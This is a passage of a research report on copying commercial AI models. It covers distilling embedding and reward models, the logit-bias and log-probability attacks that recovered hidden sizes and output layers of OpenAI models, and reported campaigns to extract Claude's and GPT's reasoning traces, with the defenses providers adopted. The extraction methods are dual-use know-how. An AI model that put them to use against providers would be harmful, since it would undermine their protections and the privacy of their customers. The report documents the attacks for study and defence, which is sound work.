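Commercial embedding vectors have a thousand or more entries, but the loss works the same way. An embedding call gives the student the whole target without sampling noise, unlike sampled text or a top-K list.

Training a student this way also avoids much of the work of building a search model. Developers normally need questions paired with passages that answer them and passages that don't. *DistilVDR* (2026) describes a student trained without either, because its teacher's vectors already reflected such labels. *TALAS* (2026) describes training only on the teacher's stored output vectors, without its internal values, which an API customer could not see.

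*NanoVDR* (2026) describes a 70-million-parameter student that learned to reproduce only its teacher's vectors for queries. Because the teacher places queries and documents in the same space, the student could search page images that the teacher had already embedded, although the student was trained without images.

### Copies of two commercial models

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and the AI company Cohere. They collected vectors for about 8.7 million web passages and search queries from a public dataset, then trained BERT large, an open model with 340 million parameters, to reproduce them. They estimated the API bill at $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere. Training took 268 hours on one rented graphics card and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

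The search scores are nDCG@10, which grades the top ten results out of 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The web search tests in the table use the same kind of text as the training data. The other 17 collections cover subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking.

| Who computes the vectors | Web search | 17 other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's model | 71.1 | 52.8 |
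| Copy of Cohere's model | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| Copy for queries, Cohere's model for documents | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI's model | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy of OpenAI's model | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Copy for queries, OpenAI's model for documents | 69.1 | 47.4 |

On web search, the Cohere copy was as good as the original. On the other collections, both copies scored nearly six points lower than the originals on average. The Cohere copy scored 53.9 on a news archive, compared with 54.1 for the original, but only 70.7 on a fact-checking collection, compared with 89.0.

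Each copy kept 89% of its original's score on the 17 collections. That percentage overstates how well the copies did, because plain keyword search also scores well above zero. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a keyword search score of 43.7 on seven of these collections. Cohere's model averages 52.3 on the same seven and its copy 49.9, so the copy kept about 70% of the original's advantage over keyword search. The OpenAI copy kept a little over half of its original's advantage.

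Tamber and colleagues also trained smaller copies on only 100,000 vectors, which would cost about a dollar at the same price per vector. On web search, the Cohere copy scored 67.5 and the OpenAI copy 59.4. They suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it started from a version of BERT, as its public tokenizer suggests, and so shared a base with the student. But OpenAI's vectors are also three times as long, which could explain the gap too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

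A student model trained on Cohere's and OpenAI's vectors, joined end to end, averaged 57.7 over six tests. It scored higher than the students trained on Cohere's vectors alone (56.7) or OpenAI's alone (55.0), but lower than the original models (59.1 and 60.2).

### What a copied embedding model is worth

*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) lists the main motives for copying as avoiding the provider's charges and offering a competing service. Even in 2024, copying was probably not the best way to do either, because a small model could roughly match OpenAI's and Cohere's models without imitating them. Tamber and colleagues mention that other researchers had trained a model from BERT base, the smaller version of BERT, that scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark. OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0.

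A copy has one advantage over an independent model, which is that it works with embeddings from the original. A customer who has already paid Cohere to embed a million documents can use the copy for new queries and lose only 0.9 points on the 17 collections. For a copy of OpenAI's model, the loss is 5.1 points.

Copying a company's embedding model does not reproduce its language model, because even a perfect copy could find relevant documents but could not generate text.

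Part of what a copy learns may not be specific to the provider. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. For two pairs of open models, the translated vectors had average cosines of 0.80 and 0.87 with the real ones and matched the right text 99% and 95% of the time. This suggests that embedding models arrange texts in broadly similar ways. On the second pair, a simpler method reached a cosine of 0.85 but almost never matched the right text, so a low cosine loss is weak evidence that a copy works, and search results are a better test.

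Since providers can't withhold the vectors, they need other defenses. Tamber and colleagues advise them to start from a base model that outsiders can't guess. They also note that Cohere had published its vectors for the dataset they used, so an outsider could have had much of the training data for free. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) reviews schemes that alter the vectors of texts with certain trigger words or certain kinds of meaning, in the hope that a copy will carry the mark. These marks may help prove copying afterwards, but they don't prevent it, and the vectors of a model that isn't a copy can happen to lie close to the mark.

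A service could also return only the similarity between a query and each document. Student models can learn from such scores, but *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) finds that they gain little when the teacher scores all the candidate documents highly. The scores are then nearly tied, and a common training loss makes the student match tiny differences.

### Ranking and training with someone else's ratings

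An outsider can use a reward score without knowing anything about how a model wrote the response. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The outsider asks a model for n responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the best. This works on a closed model with text-only access, and it changes no weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence between the chosen responses and the model's ordinary ones as

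KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

This is 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000, so about sixty times as many responses move the output only about three times as far.

The outsider can also use the scores to train a model by reinforcement learning, while the scorer stays closed. Researchers have done this with Perspective API, a closed service that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes two rewards. The first is one minus the toxicity score of the whole response, and the second rewards each sentence for how much it lowers the toxicity score. If the toxicity is 0.10 after the first sentence and 0.40 after the second, the second sentence earns −0.30. The model trained on sentence rewards became less toxic in fewer training steps than the one trained on whole-response rewards, but the researchers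 had to query the service after every sentence. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), another team used the same whole-response reward with 85,000 training prompts.

One weakness of a hosted score is that the provider can change it. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) mentions that Perspective's scores can shift over time, so it repeats the evaluation with an open classifier.

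Outsiders without a scoring service can ask a chat model for ratings instead, but the numbers may be crude. *Intermediate Distillation* (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate how similar documents were to a question. Many of the ratings were exactly 0 or 1, and the model's rankings were more informative.

### Optimizing against a copied reward

An outsider may want to train a copy of the scorer, to save money or to keep scoring after losing access. But a model trained to maximize the copy's scores may learn to produce outputs that the copy scores too highly.

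Gao and colleagues measured this with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the original. It picked the better of two responses 100,000 times, and they trained copies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those choices. They then optimized a language model's responses against a copy and checked the result with the original. The copy's score kept rising, while the original's score rose at first and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, the gain in the original's score followed

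gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the copy's size and training data. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5.

Noise explains part of this. The copy's score is the original's score plus an error, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the largest errors. In a simple model where the original's scores and the copy's errors are normally distributed and vary equally, a response 2 points above the mean on the copy is, on average, only 1 point above the mean on the original. But this kind of noise would shrink the gain, not reverse it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must follow a different pattern or that something else also contributes. One plausible cause is that optimization produces responses unlike any in the copy's training data, and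 the copy scores them too highly.

The copies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data and larger copies both helped. In one test, training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while four times as many fresh comparisons clearly improved the result.

More data helps slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the original and trained copies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K from the starting model, the best achievable gain grew roughly as

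√min(ln M, K)

Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimization may lower the original's score. An outsider who has lost access to the original could not detect this drop from the copy's score.

There is little public evidence on copying a commercial reward model. Both teams trained copies of models they could run themselves, and they kept only the winner of each comparison. A service that returns scores of 2.9 and 1.2 also shows the size of the difference, which should make each call more useful, but neither study measured by how much.

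### A commercial service that sells only scores

The closest commercial case is Jev, which the startup TypeSafe released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, presents it as a model for making decisions inside software. The customer sends a text, a question and the allowed answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer but generates no text. The distribution is itself the product, as Tang and Zheng (2026) put it in *Typed Decision Models*, so TypeSafe is in much the same position as a company that sells embeddings. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and costs $0.042 per million input tokens.

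In *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) used Jev to train rerankers, models that sort search results. The task was to predict which of five web pages an AI answer engine would cite most. Rating 757 groups of five pages with Jev cost ten cents in total. Before training, an open reranker with 0.6 billion parameters had an average rank correlation of 0.341 with the engines' citations. Training on Jev's ratings raised this to 0.467, and training on ratings from a general language model raised it to 0.444. The two results are not significantly different.

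A 4-billion-parameter student trained on both sets of ratings scored 0.542. Jev scored 0.575 when it saw all five pages together and 0.529 when it saw them one at a time, as the student did. The study found no clear difference between the student and Jev, but 229 test queries were too few to show that they were equally good. Training on ratings for only 189 queries gave 0.537, almost as high as training on both sets. Those ratings were about as useful as the engines' real citations for a similar number of queries, which gave 0.541.

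Copying Jev for every purpose seems harder than copying it for one task. The developer AutoTrust trained two open models, JEV-9B and JEV-27B, on the probabilities Jev returned, and reports average KL divergences from Jev of 0.028 and 0.025 nats. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested both models on questions about gender bias and found divergences of 0.17 to 0.25 for the smaller model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the larger. If Jev gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, a copy with a divergence of 0.025 might give it 0.82, while one with a divergence of 0.17 might give it 0.65. Both copies would still answer "yes", but software that acts only on probabilities above 0.8 would act only on the first copy's answer.

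Agreement with Jev also doesn't make an answer correct or reveal how TypeSafe trained the model, as *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) points out.

Outsiders may also not need Jev's scores. *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026), from a French news site, counted at least twenty rivals a month after Jev's release, including one from OpenAI. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that open language models performed about as well as Jev without any fine-tuning and could beat it after simple training on public and synthetic data. Wu and colleagues trained rerankers on 16,000 queries with an open teacher, and these averaged 48.3 to 50.7 on four search benchmarks, compared with 47.8 and 48.8 for two ways of using Jev. When a student model matches Jev, much of its performance may therefore come from its open base model. Bajemon and Rochet's comparison with untrained rerankers isolates what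 the ratings added.

### Training loss as a score

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that the training loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini approximated log-probabilities, so it could be used as a score. They disclosed this to Google as a security problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted some of the service's settings so that customers could no longer match reported losses to individual inputs.

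Labunets and colleagues warn that such restrictions can also hurt ordinary customers, who need the same settings to tune a model well. An outsider who only wants to adapt the model gains little from the exposed loss, because anyone who can see it can already fine-tune the model itself.

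## What researchers measured on commercial services

The losses that Google reported to its fine-tuning customers revealed more than Google intended. In early 2024, two teams described a more serious leak of the same kind. They used the scores that OpenAI's API returned to work out the internal width of closed models and, for two older models, a whole layer of weights. They were the first to publicly recover precise information about the inside of a commercial language model.

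### Why the last layer limits the scores

The output layer computes every logit, wᵢ · h + cᵢ, from the same list of numbers, h, whose length is the model's hidden size. Many large models have a hidden size of a few thousand and a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because of this difference, Khanbayov and Kurban, who knew their models' output layers, could calculate all the scores from a small share of them.

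Suppose a model has five tokens, A to E, and a hidden size of two. Call the two internal numbers x and y, ignore the constants, and let the output layer compute

A = x, B = y, C = x + y, D = x − y, E = 2x + y

For one text, x is 3 and y is 1, so the logits are (3, 1, 4, 2, 7). For a second, x is 1 and y is 2, which gives (1, 2, 3, −1, 4). For a third, x is 4 and y is 3, which gives (4, 3, 7, 1, 11), the sum of the first two lists. Any other text gives a weighted sum of the first two lists, so no text could produce (4, 3, 7, 1, 12).

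These score lists have a rank of two, the same as the hidden size, so an outsider with enough complete lists can find the hidden size by computing their rank. Golowich and colleagues measured an approximate limit on rank across whole continuations, but for the next token the limit is exact, apart from rounding, because of the arithmetic of the output layer.

The weights stay partly ambiguous. The toy model could store x + y and y instead of x and y. Its output layer would then compute A as the first number minus the second, and every score would stay the same. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, always have this ambiguity. An outsider can recover the output layer only "up to symmetries", meaning in an unknown coordinate system.

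### Hidden sizes and a recovered layer

No commercial service returned complete score lists. Both teams filled in the missing scores by combining log-probabilities with logit bias. At the time, OpenAI allowed both in the same request.

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, first tested their method on six open models. For five of them, its estimate of the hidden size was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, it estimated 757 instead of 768, because at normal precision that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, the team then measured five commercial models.

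| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. The researchers extracted the full output layer only for ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. After they aligned the extracted layers with the real ones, the typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the instruct version. The chat version would have cost about four times as much.

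In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, working separately at the University of Southern California, collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from a February 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. They estimated that the model's hidden size was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed it was actually 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate.

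That guess is less certain than the measurement. It is right only if about 500 of the 6,000 outputs were faulty. Hidden sizes are also not always powers of two, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and some Llama models have 5,120 or 6,656. A size of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement without any faulty outputs. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so those figures can't be used to check the guess.

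Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 do. They add that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its weights at a time.

### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Near 1, values in a common 32-bit format are about 0.0000001 apart, while those in a 16-bit format called BF16 are about 0.008 apart. AI companies often use 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time, but rarely disclose the format. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed that the top 20 log-probabilities at one position are usually enough to identify the format of the logits.

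This works because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each one. Suppose a format can store only multiples of one-eighth, and three of the logits are 2.125, 0.75 and 0.25. If the number subtracted, which is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, is 3.137, the log-probabilities are −1.012, −2.387 and −2.887. None of these is a multiple of one-eighth, but the gaps between them, 1.375 and 0.5, are. Real formats have finer spacing that varies with the size of the number, but the gaps show the same kind of regularity.

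The team tested each commercial model on 100 prompts. *Precision extraction*, their longer write-up, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had BF16 logits. For each model, at least 97 prompts gave the same result. The BF16 result is more certain than the 32-bit one, because 20 scores would almost never all fit such a coarse format by chance. The method gives 32 bits whenever no coarser format fits, so a service that rescaled 16-bit logits before the softmax could also produce a 32-bit result.

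A customer could use this method to detect that a provider had switched, without announcing it, to a format that is cheaper to run. It doesn't help anyone adapt the model, because it reveals only how the service stores its logits, and the rest of the model may use other formats. Adding a little random noise to the returned scores defeats the method.

### Disclosure and the changes of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. Their web summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They notified the affected companies in December 2023 and waited the customary 90 days. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The team deleted the data it had extracted from OpenAI's models. The method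 did not work on Anthropic's models because Anthropic had never offered logit bias.

Google and OpenAI both limited the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. On OpenAI's API, the bias still affects which token the model writes but no longer changes the returned log-probabilities. Customers worked this out on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one said they had used the bias to fill the short list of returned scores with the tokens they cared about, and asked for another way to do it. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the change happened around March 4, and the list could now contain 20 tokens instead of five.

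The longer list gave customers more scores per request, but the other change mattered more for anyone who wanted the complete distribution. Before March 2024, customers could get around the top-five limit by paying for more calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that getting a complete distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take 25,000 calls, or about 133,000 allowing for small random differences in OpenAI's responses. Since the change, the top-20 limit has been much harder to get around, and Nie and colleagues' calculation of the uncertainty for top-K responses applies more directly.

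### What the defenses cost

Separating logit bias from log-probabilities doesn't rule the method out, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it makes the method about ten times as expensive. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the space of possible outputs would cost $512 with top-five log-probabilities and $16,384 with logit bias and text alone. Those figures leave out random differences between responses. Accounting for them would raise the $512 to about $2,700.

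Removing logit bias would block the published methods, but customers use it to ban words or restrict answers to a fixed set. Carlini and colleagues also list imitating fine-tuning among its legitimate uses, citing steering work by Liu and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer whose company was moving from OpenAI to Gemini asked Google to add the setting because several of the company's products depended on it. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models. A provider could preserve some of these uses by letting customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores by chosen amounts.

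Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to every customer, and it protects some secrets better than others. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added noise to the logits of a toy model with hidden size 64. The error in the recovered output layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct hidden size when the noise was about as large as the logits.

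Other defenses change the model. A different kind of output layer could remove the limit on rank, but a provider would have to train a new model, and the design that Carlini and colleagues sketch needs a very large extra layer. They also disguised the hidden size of a finished model at little expense by adding dummy dimensions, which made GPT-2 Small's hidden size look like 1,024 instead of 768.

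An outsider could get around rate limits by spreading requests over many accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to pool records of all its users' prompts, which would put their privacy at risk.

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security flaw, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers need not change their APIs, because the same measurements do providers little harm and let customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

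### What the recovered layer is worth for fine-tuning

An output layer contains only a small share of a large model's weights. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has about 262 million weights (a hidden size of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. In the toy model, an outsider who had recovered the layer would know how to turn x and y into five scores, but couldn't compute x and y for a new text. The earlier layers, which compute x and y, contain nearly everything the model has learned. The outsider also couldn't put an altered output layer back into the provider's service.

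Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and Finlayson and colleagues write that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model.

The layer could make it cheaper to copy a model from its complete scores. A few thousand scores determine the rest, so an outsider who has already mapped the output space needs fewer calls for each further distribution. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800 calls instead of 25,000 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming the access that OpenAI offered before March 2024. Complete scores for a 500-token answer would still take about 400,000 calls, while a single call returns the text. Paying for those scores would be a very poor use of money, because the student models that Nie and colleagues trained on written solutions acquired 96% of their teacher's gain in mathematics without any scores.

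### Whether later work reached the deeper layers

Carlini and colleagues were more worried that if outsiders could recover any weights of a commercial model, extensions of the method might recover more. But they saw no obvious way to get past the last layer. In their web summary, they answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the method could be extended to a whole model, because a single nonlinear step is enough to break it.

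No later study covered in this report recovers a deeper layer of a commercial language model. Published results may understate what is possible, since Carlini and colleagues tested only models that OpenAI had given them permission to test, but later research also gives reasons why progress has been hard.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta removed most of the ambiguity in the recovered weights of the same layer for a model with 1 million parameters, leaving only an unknown rotation. At September 2025 prices, the necessary outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. The team roughly extrapolated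 that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors.

In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the output layer of a small open model, up to a change of coordinates, without log-probabilities. They used only logit bias and the tokens the model chose. This confirms that hiding log-probabilities does not fully protect the output layer while logit bias remains available. They did not test a commercial service.

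Below the last layer, many different sets of weights can produce identical outputs. In one of Khilar's toy models, 87.5% of the weights in an inner matrix had no effect on any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. The percentage is high partly because the inputs were designed to use only 8 of the model's 64 dimensions, and a real model probably uses a larger share of its weights. Khilar's argument explains why exact recovery fails, but someone who wants to use or tune a copy doesn't need the provider's original weights. Any set that behaves the same way would do, and finding one is a separate problem.

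Two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did recover inner structure, but under very different conditions. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used 8,193 queries to find the directions of the weights in one inner block of a small image model. Their average alignment was above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. With a rebuilt block in place, the model made the same prediction as before more than 92% of the time. But the researchers had to feed numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, whereas an ordinary API accepts text and returns only what comes out of the last layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) also studies isolated blocks. These results could matter to a company that splits a model between its own servers and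 a customer's machine, since the customer might then be able to query a block directly.

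## What reported copying campaigns collected

In the copying that AI companies complain about, a competitor sends a model millions of requests and trains its own model on the replies. This is simpler than recovering part of a commercial model's weights, which has so far been a research exercise. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three US government agencies published accounts of such copying campaigns. They describe competitors collecting text, and sometimes images, far more often than scores of any kind.

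### Three campaigns against Claude

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

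| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for answers, uncontroversial rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision, and later Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's campaign is the only one of the three in which anything like a score appears. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and, according to Anthropic, used it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A grade like this can arrive as ordinary text, so the customer doesn't need log-probabilities to get it. For example, if the criteria have five parts and Claude marks each as met or not,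 the reply gives a reward from 0 to 5.

Anthropic's post doesn't mention log-probabilities at all. That says little about whether the laboratories wanted them, because Claude's API does not return them.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected better data from the newer model, but this doesn't show how much its own model benefited.

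### The growing interest in reasoning traces

The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes its findings on distillation. In the largest campaign, operators affiliated with Alibaba held 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total for the three campaigns in February's post. The operators sought Claude's reasoning transcripts. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500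 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent conversations between their own models and their users to Claude, then trained on Claude's responses. This would have given them Claude's answers to real customer requests. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

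OpenAI made a similar complaint in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, which described an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the company's term for hidden reasoning traces. The earliest activity it found was in the first week of July. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored user conversations. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence.

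The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already called reasoning traces a prime target in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Tests by Anthropic suggest why copiers would want them. Student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summarized traces, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news account of the company's later post on its defenses.

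### The advisory from three US agencies

The broadest accusation came in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

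These sources give more detail than the AI companies about which models' data was supposedly used for which other models. They say, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3. The skills they list include mathematics, software engineering, legal work, creative writing, customer service dialogue and image creation.

The agencies' dates for DeepSeek can't all be right as written. They write that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but kept updating V3 after that, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one.

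The lists are more informative about scores than Anthropic's posts, because they include models that returned them. For example, OpenAI's API gave the top 20 log-probabilities for GPT-4o, so Moonshot could have collected scores along with GPT-4o's text. The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot mention reasoning, fine-tuning data and particular skills, but no log-probabilities. This is only weak evidence that the companies didn't collect them, because the agencies were writing to help providers spot campaigns and had no particular reason to record which optional settings the requests used. Scores would also have been awkward to use unless both models split text into the same tokens.

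Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. Anyone can run that model and read all of its logits, so Moonshot didn't need an API to get them.

| Account | Accused | Reported volume | What the operators sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges | Coding, tool use, reasoning, written grades |
| The Hacker News on Anthropic's September report, largest campaign | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 151 million exchanges | Reasoning transcripts |
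| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six Chinese companies | Billions of tokens | Reasoning and many specific skills |
| OpenAI, September | Partly people linked to Moonshot | – | Protected reasoning |

### What the countermeasures achieved

Both companies have since reported large improvements in protecting reasoning traces, though they measure different things. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, that early evidence suggested a drop of around 90% to 99% in the data distillers harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

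This measurement is valuable because it comes from real traffic, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. If some distillers found a method its systems miss, the count would fall even though the copying continued. The range is also wide, since a 90% fall leaves ten times as much data as a 99% fall. Even the 1% left after a 99% fall may be a lot. If every exchange in the Alibaba campaign had yielded one trace, 1% of them would be 1.5 million traces, and Nie and colleagues' student models needed only 2,000 written solutions for school mathematics. A company trying to match Claude across many harder skills would need far more, but nobody has published how much.

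In internal tests, OpenAI had models try to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) also reported. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an AI-generated brief, adds that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, which is still more than four times the 0.2% rate for earlier prompts.

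According to the same brief, OpenAI used six attacking models. A determined company can try attacks those six did not, and defenses usually work best against attacks their designers anticipated. But the test may understate the protection in practice, because an operator who needs hundreds of attempts for each trace pays for all of them and is more likely to lose the account. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, often as whole networks.

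None of these figures covers ordinary answers, which both companies have to keep selling. Both also show summaries of the reasoning. A competitor can still train on the answers and the summaries, and reinforcement learning afterwards may make up for the missing traces, as Javaheri and colleagues found. Distillers can also move to a provider with weaker protection, which is one reason Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defenses.

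### What other customers pay for them

Protections against copying also burden honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged some developers had to update their software, because API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the conversation history when they use certain newer models. Older Claude models also can't read reasoning from newer ones, so a developer who switches models in the middle of a task may lose the earlier working. OpenAI has a comparable rule. O'Shei explains that if a customer's program edits an earlier message, the API drops the protected reasoning that followed it. An agent that shortens a long history to save money might then have to work through the same problem again.

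Anthropic's filters wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since September 24, 2026, the company has charged for blocked requests when the filter that blocked them meets that standard. A customer who sends two million legitimate requests a month could therefore pay for up to 2,000 that were wrongly blocked. Even at that error rate, most blocked requests could be legitimate. If one request in 5,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, a filter checking a million requests would catch at most 200 real attempts and might block almost 1,000 legitimate requests.

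The agencies advise providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful for training. For a customer suspected by mistake, this could be worse than a failed request, because the customer may rely on a slightly degraded answer without knowing that anything is wrong.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. The accused companies, or the resellers they went through, were often paying customers.

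### How much distillation contributed

The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy rather than a supplement, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more moderate, saying that distillation gives China a reliable way to remain "an even faster follower". According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), the spread of distillation could also undercut US curbs on selling advanced chips to China, because Chinese developers can draw on American models' abilities.

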